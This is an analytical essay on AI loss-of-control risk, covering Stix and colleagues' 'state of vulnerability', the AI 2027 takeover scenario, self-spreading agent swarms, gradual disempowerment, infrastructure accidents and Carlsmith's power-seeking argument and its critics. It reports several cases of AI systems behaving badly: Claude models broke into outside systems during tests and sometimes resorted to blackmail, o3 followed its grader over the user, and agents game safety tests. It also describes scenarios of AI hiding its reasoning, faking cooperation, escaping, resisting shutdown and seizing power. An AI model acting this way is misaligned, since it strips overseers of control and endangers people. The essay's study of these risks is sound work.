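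Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in use may have a fault that the tests miss. A company that runs 3,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers use the agent a million times a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that customers' tasks resemble the tests, but customers usually find uses that the developer never tried. The gap in Claude's safety training shows how this assumption can fail.

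A company may also know about a flaw and judge it tolerable. Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both flaws in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models.

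Using the models was not necessarily reckless. Every large model has known flaws, and most of these do little harm in most uses. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, an Anthropic researcher, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. On that view, refusing to use any model with a flaw would give up a great deal for little gain in safety. Competition makes companies more willing to accept this argument, because a delay loses them customers now, while the harm it prevents might never have happened.

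How much a flaw matters depends on what the system can do and what people let it do. Motivated reasoning in a chatbot produces bad answers, which the user may notice. In an agent with access to a company's servers, the same flaw can lead the agent to conclude that a restriction does not apply to it. A company that judges the flaw tolerable when it releases the model, then keeps widening the agent's access, is relying on a judgment it made about a different use.

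### Use inside the company

An AI model can do useful work, and cause damage, before it is released to the public. AI companies use their own agents to write code and run experiments, and such an agent may be able to change the software that trains the next model or monitors other agents. Stix and colleagues therefore class AI research and development as a high-stakes use, alongside critical infrastructure and the military.

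A reward-seeking research agent would be a problem even if it did not have the goal of escaping human control. If its score depended on how well the next model did in safety tests, it could raise the score by making the tests easier to pass. Staff who relied on its results would then know less about the next model than they thought. Internal use has some safety advantages, since the company can watch a small number of agents closely and withdraw them at once. But these advantages depend on someone actually watching the agents, and outsiders have little means of checking whether anyone does.

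Testing can create a similar opportunity. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, a mistake in setting up the test environment gave the models internet access, so they could reach outside systems even though nobody had put them to productive use.

### The conditions for loss of control

Most misaligned systems will never cause loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires an AI system to have the capability to undermine human control, the propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. For example, a model inclined to copy itself to other computers poses little danger of this kind if it cannot get onto a network.

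The three conditions are harder to separate in practice than in theory. More capable systems are more useful, so people give them more access. They are also better at recognising tests, which makes their propensities harder to measure. Progress in capability can therefore bring all three conditions closer to being met, even if training makes the systems no more inclined to misbehave.

Because researchers know so little about capabilities and propensities, Stix and colleagues concentrate on opportunity. They distinguish an AI system's affordances, its means of affecting the world, from its permissions, which determine how it may use them. An email account is an affordance, and a rule that a person must approve each message restricts the system's permissions. Their main advice, an old principle of computer security, is to give a system only the permissions it needs for its task. They note that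 future systems might manipulate users into granting more.

Stix and colleagues think that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" unless it deliberately manages the trend. In this state, advanced AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough capability, resources and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a plain malfunction, in which a system fails without pursuing any unintended aim, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

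A malfunctioning system does not hide its fault or resist repair, so people can usually stop it more easily than a misaligned one. The exceptions are when damage spreads faster than people can respond, or when they cannot manage without the system during repairs. For example, one wrong reading by an AI that balanced a national electricity supply could cause lasting harm if it set off failures in hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks.

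Their prediction is based on two plausible trends. AI capabilities keep growing, and companies and governments have economic and military reasons to use AI in more important work with less supervision.

The trends do not establish that any system, or group of systems, will have enough access to cause loss of control. A society could use AI in every hospital, bank and power station while keeping the systems separate and replaceable, much as it relies on many fallible people without giving any of them control of everything. The best reply is that AI systems are less independent of one another than people are, because thousands of organisations may use copies of the same model, and one fault could affect all of them at once. So it seems likely that society will become vulnerable to damage that is extremely costly to contain. Vulnerability to permanent loss of control is less certain, and Stix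 and colleagues argue for it from theory without estimating its probability.

They also claim that a society in this state would very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because nobody can permanently rule out misalignment or malfunction. If the chance of a serious trigger stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance of a trigger ever occurring is only about 14 per cent. The claim therefore holds only if safety measures fail to keep reducing the risk.

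Stix and colleagues recommend measures to hold the danger in "perennial suspension", including rules about where AI may be used, rigorous testing, constant monitoring and emergency plans. These measures could lower the yearly chance, but people would have to maintain them for as long as the vulnerability lasted. That may be hardest after a long period without accidents, when an approval step that has never caught anything looks like a waste of time.

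## How control could be lost: seizure, surrender and accident

People may still stop an AI system in time even if it has the capability, propensity and opportunity to undermine human control. There are roughly four kinds of scenario in which they fail: a takeover by AI that has helped to improve itself, a group of agents that spreads and persists across the internet, a slow handover of decisions from people to machines, and an accident in essential services. The slow handover and the accident don't require any system to resist its operators.

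### Takeover after recursive self-improvement

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI takeover almost month by month. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach general human-level ability, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

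They measure the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the scenario the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March. By then OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. This workforce yields only a fourfold speed-up because of bottlenecks, such as the time experiments take, and because extra programming brings less and less benefit. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 4 would make overall progress 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 times as fast as before.

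Over 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Meanwhile the company loses the ability to check its systems. Agent-3 no longer has to reason in words and instead passes itself long lists of numbers, which can carry over 1,000 times more information but which people cannot read. People need several days to check one day of its work. Its good behaviour in tests could mean that it has learned the company's rules or that it is biding its time. At this stage Agent-3 does what looks good to OpenBrain, much like the reward-seeking models in the experiments on o3, and is not plotting against anyone. Because China has stolen an earlier model, OpenBrain is reluctant to slow down,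 and it uses Agent-3 to help align the next generation.

The scenario then has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI waits until there are enough robots and then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside researchers and returns to systems with readable reasoning, which lets them catch misalignment as it emerges. Humans keep control in this ending, but only a small group of company leaders and officials holds it.

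The table sets out what has to happen for the race ending, and what could prevent it.

| What must happen | Where people could break the chain |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most of the work of AI research | Companies limit what research agents do without human direction |
| The gains outweigh bottlenecks such as scarce chips | Companies or governments limit computing power for experiments |
| New systems have dangerous unintended aims that tests miss | Developers keep the systems' reasoning readable, and stop if they cannot check it |
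| The company goes on widening the systems' access | Outside evaluators or regulators can halt use inside the company |
| AI acquires the robots, factories and power supplies to manage without people | People keep physical control of these |

The last step is the slowest because it involves building things. Until it is complete, even a hostile superintelligence would depend on people to keep its chips running. But it would have a strong reason to appear cooperative, and people who saw no problem would not use the power they still had. Stopping the process at an earlier step is therefore more dependable. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story becomes more optimistic.

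Kokotajlo's team has since argued for a treaty to break the chain. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the team recommended a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with companies open about everything except their models' weights. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the team's alternative scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which such a deal bans runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious alignment work.

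### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The takeover scenario depends heavily on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Suppose each doubling of AI algorithms' efficiency makes research *s* times faster, but the next doubling needs *k* times as much research because the easy ideas have already been used. Each doubling then takes *k/s* times as long as the one before.

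If *s* is 2, *k* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 months, then 6¾, then about 5. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months, so progress would accelerate until it hit some physical limit. If *s* is instead 1.5 and *k* is 2, the doublings take 12, 16 and about 21 months, and progress slows down even though AI keeps helping. Showing that progress will accelerate therefore requires evidence that the gain from AI outpaces the growing difficulty of the research, not just that AI makes researchers faster.

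Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on a new model, said in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, but the new model scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

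At the end of November, though, DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told Morris (2026) in an interview for the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because if research is getting harder, AI may contribute a great deal without progress speeding up. Where they conflict, the October report deserves more weight, since it rests on measurements and Kavukcuoglu heads a company that wants to lead the field.

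OpenAI's data seem to point the other way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown.

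AI-driven research is only one possible cause of this change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human work and unused computing power had accumulated while pretraining was stalled, and the loss fell quickly once OpenAI fixed the problem. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's explanation well. Thezvi nevertheless expects progress to keep accelerating.

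Pretraining loss also has problems as a measure. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that, given the uncertainty about alignment, companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

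Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026) describes a note in which METR researchers try to explain why two capability indices stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. One of the indices, from the research group Epoch AI, had sped up earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

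That earlier change suggests another explanation for the recent speed-up at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that OpenAI sped up once in 2024 and Anthropic once in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

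The best evidence on the other side concerns researchers' productivity. Anthropic has said that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have probably more than doubled what individual researchers there achieve. METR's redacted study of Anthropic provides more direct evidence, finding that AI may be doubling the pace of progress. It is also more recent than *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, in which Todd judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

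AI is very probably speeding up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at one leading company. Nobody has shown that the feedback is strong enough to cause runaway progress. A single doubling of speed is consistent with both calculations above, and distinguishing between them would require several years of data or much better estimates of *s* and *k*.

The timetable of *AI 2027* looks too fast on at least one measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that by March 2027 AI might complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 per cent reliability. On METR's usual measure, today's models complete tasks that take about a working week, with 50 per cent reliability. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year takes 5.6 doublings, which at the current rate would take about 20 months, until mid-2028. Kokotajlo's team had already pushed back its dates by early 2026. It then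 expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026). Given the progress of coding agents since then, that revision may have gone too far.

### Agents that spread across the internet

AI could do enormous damage without becoming superintelligent or acquiring factories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that he feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. His fear grew out of an incident at another company, OpenAI, whose agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could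 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Damage of $300 billion would score about 78 on the scale Stix and colleagues use, well above the 62 at which bounded loss of control begins. The losses would come from interrupted services, as hospitals lost patient records, shops could not take payments, and companies had to disconnect systems they could no longer trust. People would still run the government and own the computers, but they could not rely on anything connected to a network until someone had cleaned it.

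For this to happen, the agents would have to pursue an unintended aim together and get into new systems faster than the owners could repair them. They would also have to keep running after their developer had noticed and shut down the original copies, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The most capable models need large amounts of specialised hardware, so hijacking a million home computers would not by itself be enough to run one. Relatively few organisations own that hardware, and they have strong reasons to watch for unauthorised use.

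In *AI 2027*, a similar capability appears in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself to other servers and avoid detection, though how well it would do over the following weeks is "unknown and in doubt". The same uncertainty applies to Amodei's fear. He has seen unreleased models that most critics have not, but the essay gives no calculation for the 6 to 12 months, and taking over the entire internet is a far stronger claim than infecting a large part of it. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

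A weaker version of the scenario, in which an AI system persists without taking over anything, is easier to believe, because ordinary malicious software has long been able to do this. Starting in 2008, the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers, and security companies were still finding it a decade later. An infection that could change its methods when people responded would be harder to remove, even if it affected only a small share of the world's computers.

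The spread could take hours or days and the clean-up months or years, so the best opportunities to stop it come early. Developers can keep test systems isolated and give agents no more access than they need. Once agents have escaped, the developer can shut down the copies it runs, and data-centre operators can look for others. Later, thousands of separate organisations have to do the clean-up, and any of them may miss something. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) places the turning point between levels 3 and 4 of its five-level scale, where the ability to reverse course may start to break down. At level 4, people are "racing against" a system that may be concealing its behaviour and working against its safeguards.

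### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without an attack. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, ideas need people to adopt and repeat them, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can take over these roles, these institutions will depend less on people, which weakens one of the main reasons to treat them well. Eventually, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted by Chin and colleagues).

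**The economy.** A company replaces staff because AI is cheaper or better, and its competitors have to follow. Wages fall as a share of income, so workers also matter less as customers, and more of the economy consists of AI-run companies selling to one another. People may still get richer for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

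**Culture.** AI produces a growing share of the news, songs and advice people consume, and becomes some people's main companion. Until now, ideas that harmed everyone who held them had some trouble spreading, because they needed living people to pass them on. AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to each other, and the ideas that spread best are not necessarily good for people.

If a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike is a serious threat to it. If AI replaces workers and that share falls to 5 per cent, the government can hold out longer than the strikers. AI can also replace the officials and soldiers who might have refused an order. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or consent has fewer reasons to treat them well, though it may continue to do so.

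People have usually dealt with a failure in one of these areas by using their influence in another. Voters make governments regulate companies, workers strike against governments, and journalists and campaigners embarrass both. If all three areas come to depend on AI at about the same time, these remedies weaken together. Companies with most of the money can influence both the law and what people read, and voters who get their information from AI may not notice that they have lost influence. This could happen without any AI system intending it, even if each one does what its owner asked.

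One objection is that people would still own the companies and have the vote. Shareholders can dismiss a board that no longer serves them, whether people or AI systems do the work. Politicians already court pensioners, who do not work. Norway has remained a democracy while drawing great wealth from oil, which needs few workers. If people disliked the changes AI brought, they could tax AI companies, share out the proceeds and reserve certain decisions for humans.

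This is a good objection to the idea that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, and it is strongest early on, while people still understand the institutions and can run them. It weakens with time. Ownership protects only owners, and most people own few shares. Owners who rely on AI to tell them how their company is doing may be unable to use their rights well. Property rights and election results also need someone to enforce them, and the pensioners' position depends on a state that still needs the working population. A country that reversed course alone might fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

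Whether people could reverse the process therefore depends on how far it had gone and how much they would have to give up to reverse it. The process would probably take years or decades, so people would have many chances to intervene but no obvious deadline for doing so. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI gains, and directly strengthening human influence. Measurement matters most here, because people who are getting richer may not look for signs that they are losing influence.

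### Accident without misalignment

An accident could take away people's control of vital services within minutes, even if every system were pursuing its intended goal. Stix and colleagues gave the example of an AI that balances a national electricity supply and acts on one wrong reading. For this error to become a disaster, the AI must be able to act without waiting for approval, other services must depend on the electricity, the failure must spread faster than people can respond, and there must be no adequate way to run things by hand.

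Large accidents of this kind happened long before AI agents existed. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio electricity company stopped working without the operators noticing. Local faults built up for more than an hour, and then the network collapsed across parts of the United States and Canada within minutes, cutting power to about 50 million people. Most had it back within a few days because engineers understood the network and could restart it in sections.

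AI could make such accidents worse because it acts quickly and because many organisations may use the same model. If a fault spread from one site and the number of affected sites doubled every minute, there would be about 1,000 after 10 minutes and 33,000 after 15, so an engineer who took 15 minutes to find the cause would be far too late to contain it. Shared models could also make backups less reliable. If a main control system and its backup each fail on one day in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. But if they run the same model and share its faults, both may fail on nearly one day in a thousand, so the backup adds almost no protection.

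Operators can break this chain most easily before anything goes wrong, by using different systems for the main service and its backup, introducing updates at a few sites first, and practising running the service by hand. Once a failure has begun, automatic cut-outs help because they work even if nobody understands it. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, and they began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in one futures market. Pausing trading for a while does little harm, but a hospital ventilator or an electricity grid needs a safe way to keep working.

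Most accidents of this kind would be painful but recoverable. A lasting loss of control is possible if restarting one service requires another that is also down, or if the people who knew how to run things without AI have retired. Whether the accident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The wording of the *International AI Safety Report* would cover AI systems that keep issuing harmful commands nobody can stop. Systems that have crashed would not qualify, even if the crash left people without water, because they are not operating outside anyone's control.

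### What people would lose

The philosopher Adam Bales, whose 2024 work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get the things they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Bales was writing about AI takeover, but the three forms also help in comparing scenarios without a takeover. The times in the table are rough judgments.

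| Scenario | Main form of loss | Does it need superintelligence? | Time until the loss is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after self-improvement | Domination, and possibly extinction | Yes, in *AI 2027* | Months to years |
| Agents spreading across the internet | Incapacitation | No, but it needs great skill at hacking and evasion | Hours to weeks |
| Gradual disempowerment | Disenfranchisement | No, but it needs AI that can cheaply replace most human work | Years to decades |
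| Accident in critical services | Incapacitation | No | Seconds to days |

A dominated population might be well fed and have modern medicine, but it could act only with permission. An incapacitated population could still govern itself and set its own goals, but it couldn't carry them out until the networks or the water supply worked again. A disenfranchised population may be comfortable and free in daily life, but the large decisions no longer depend on it. People who care mainly about welfare may consider mild disenfranchisement a small loss and prefer it to a long power cut. Those who think humanity should choose its own future will prefer the power cut.

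One form can also lead to another. AI that already ran most of the economy and the state would need much less force to take over, because fewer people would be in a position to refuse. A severe accident might persuade a government to hand more decisions to AI, since only AI could act quickly enough to prevent the next one. But a botnet that did great damage and then failed could frighten governments into imposing limits on AI research that they would otherwise have rejected.

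## The argument that loss of control is a severe risk, premise by premise

The most widely discussed version of this argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. Carlsmith considered how likely it is that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower humanity. This outcome is takeover, the most extreme kind of active loss of control. Gradual disempowerment, accidents and misuse are separate risks, so a low estimate of takeover risk would not mean that AI as a whole is safe.

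The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. First, they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Second, they make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Third, that model is accurate enough to represent the consequences of gaining power over people. A route planner for delivery vans has the second property to some degree but lacks the third, because its model doesn't include the fact that its owner could replace it.

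| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems in use seek power on a large scale, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
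| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and in May 2022 raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He called the numbers unstable and offered them mainly so that people could say where they disagreed with him.

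### Whether companies can and will build such systems

Carlsmith gave the first premise a 65 per cent chance of coming true within the following half-century. Five years later, most of the doubt about it has gone, because AI agents already plan long tasks and can break into computer systems. It is less clear whether they have the third property, since a model that can explain why generals cut supply lines may not use that knowledge in its own work. Systems that only just meet the premise's description are also much less dangerous than the ones people fear.

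Much of Carlsmith's doubt about the second premise came from the possibility that useful work would not require such systems. Specialised programs might together design drugs or run factories without any of them making broad plans. That may still prove true for some work. A hospital, for example, might well prefer a program that only reads scans. But companies already compete to sell general-purpose agents, because an agent that completes a whole task saves more labour than a program that needs instructions at every step.

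Another doubt is how quickly such systems will reach positions where they could do great harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and the spread of those products through society. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, but people and organisations still have to learn how to use the editor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical work, this last stage lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly.

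If they are right, people will have years to find faults before AI runs anything vital. A system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, and its owners could restrict and monitor it as they do other software. Ordinary safeguards like these have made aviation very safe, though early aircraft were not.

Some critics accept that AI will spread gradually but reject the comparison with earlier technologies such as electricity. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still differ fundamentally from earlier ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that Narayanan himself foresees AI to which chief executives could hand over most of their big decisions, something electricity never made possible.

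A more serious problem is that a takeover may not depend on institutions that are slow to adopt AI. AI companies use their own agents as soon as the agents work, and an agent can break into a computer whose owner has not adopted it. Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence that society will not soon become unable to manage without AI, but weaker evidence against a disaster that starts inside an AI company.

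### Whether aligned systems are much harder to build

Carlsmith's third premise is that it will be difficult to build systems that don't seek power in the situations they actually meet. A company could safely use a system that would seek power in other situations, as long as the system never met them. Limiting its abilities, tools and surroundings would help prevent that. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very hard but was much less sure about this weaker kind, which is why he gave the premise a probability of only 40 per cent. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, and fear of lawsuits and regulation to make companies cautious.

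The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual evidence for the premise doesn't show misalignment severe enough to threaten humanity. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed everything else. The standard examples involve much simpler failures. In one, a program rewarded for the height of a red block's top edge stood the block on its end instead of stacking it on a blue one.

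Thorstad adds that language models understand instructions much better than such programs do. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on the grounds that the purpose of a cure was to save lives.

This removes one reason for the old fear that a machine would do terrible things because it took an order too literally, but a system can still understand what people want and do something else, as o3 did when it followed its grader instead of the user. Claude models behaved well in conversation but sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as agents, so a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what the same model would do with tools and a task to finish.

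Thorstad's point about size still holds, because none of these failures shows a system prepared to disempower humanity, and most were easy to correct once someone noticed them. There is now better support for the half of the premise about misaligned systems looking attractive to use, since companies have released models with flaws they had already described in print. How much harder it is to build aligned systems depends on how far alignment training carries over to new situations, and the experimental results on that are mixed.

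### Whether misaligned systems would seek power

A misaligned system might have an odd but harmless aim and still seek power. The main reason to expect this is that some things, called instrumental goals, are useful for achieving many different ends. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, described several in 2008, and Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis. A system that wants only to calculate more digits of pi would calculate more of them if it kept running, kept the same goal and acquired more computers. People who might switch it off would be an obstacle to that aim. Bostrom also holds that intelligence can go with almost any aim, so on his view making the system more intelligent would not make it kinder.

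Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. The second is that most intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The third is that they will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Only the first is easy to defend. Thorstad says he would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because he also cares about other people and the law.

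#### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. Thorstad explains their model, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power the agent has in state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. Later rewards count for less, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and the formula subtracts this because power concerns the future. E is the average over the different sets of rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has more power in a state from which it could do well whichever set of rewards it had.

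Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of assigning the rewards, and that moving towards such states tends to be the best choice. To see why in a simplified case, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or enter a room from which it can reach any one of three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and shutdown comes first in only 6. If every ranking is equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown three times in four. If the room leads to 99 outcomes, it avoids shutdown 99 times in 100.

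Thorstad replies by counting outcomes in the same way, but replaces shutdown with nine harmless outcomes, such as counting nine different flocks of sheep. The best of the twelve outcomes will then be harmless three times in four. If the theorem describes real systems, engineers could make them safe by adding enough harmless outcomes. If a capable system would instead treat all nine as much the same as shutdown, the number of outcomes is not a good guide to its behaviour.

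He also objects that training does not shuffle values at random. Someone who prefers helping an old woman across the road to robbing her is not lucky to lack the opposite preference, and adding blackmail and murder to their options does not make them more likely to commit a crime. This objection is the more important one, because the theorem shows what most possible goals would favour, whereas the risk depends on the goals that training produces.

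#### What an unknown goal can tell us

Two other philosophers reach similar conclusions without relying on a theory of training. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, allows that a superintelligence's desires might be drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what a rational agent would then do. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

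One of those three biases is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The biases Gallow describes are also weak, since a bias toward one of *n* options means only that the agent chooses it with a probability above 1/*n*.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what acquiring vast resources is supposed to be better than. On the account he considers most plausible, action A promotes goal G compared with action B if

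P(G, given A) > P(G, given B).

Vast resources are better than none for almost any goal, but an agent can usually settle for moderate resources, and many goals gain nothing from more. Someone who wants to buy a stick of chewing gum now is as likely to succeed with a dollar as with a million. A defender could answer that people will give AI more ambitious tasks, such as making a company as profitable as possible. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals AI will have, and the original argument was meant to work without such a claim.

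In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of that argument. He proves that several kinds of power are instrumental goals in at least a weak sense, but also that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals would prefer. Agents may value different kinds of power because an agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants to prevent a few bad ones, while an agent that cares about a single rare outcome wants the means to bring it about.

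The problem largely disappears when an agent could gain something close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Suppose an agent values complete success at 1 and failure at 0, and expects 0.6 if it keeps cooperating. It does better by trying to seize power if the attempt has more than a 60 per cent chance of success. If cooperation gives it 0.99, the attempt needs a chance above 99 per cent. So the incentive to seize power depends on how satisfied the agent is without it and on how strong everyone else is. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts little about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and trying to get it has serious downsides.

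*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow more directly by arguing that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, so it doesn't depend on a survey of possible desires. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid early shutdown, but the argument doesn't establish how strong that reason is, and it would be weak for an agent halfway through a spreadsheet.

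Together, these criticisms defeat the idea that nearly any goal would lead a capable system to disempower humanity. They weaken Carlsmith's fourth premise less, because it requires only that some of the misaligned systems in use seek power. Companies run huge numbers of agents with varied training and tasks, so the premise could be true even if most of them are harmless. Carlsmith's own doubts were more practical. Smaller failures should give warning, some systems may lack the time or ability to do much damage, and companies have every reason to avoid a mistake that causes $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

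#### Systems with many motives

Dario Amodei thinks the argument also misdescribes the systems that companies build. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". According to Anthropic's research, models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out for itself that power would help.

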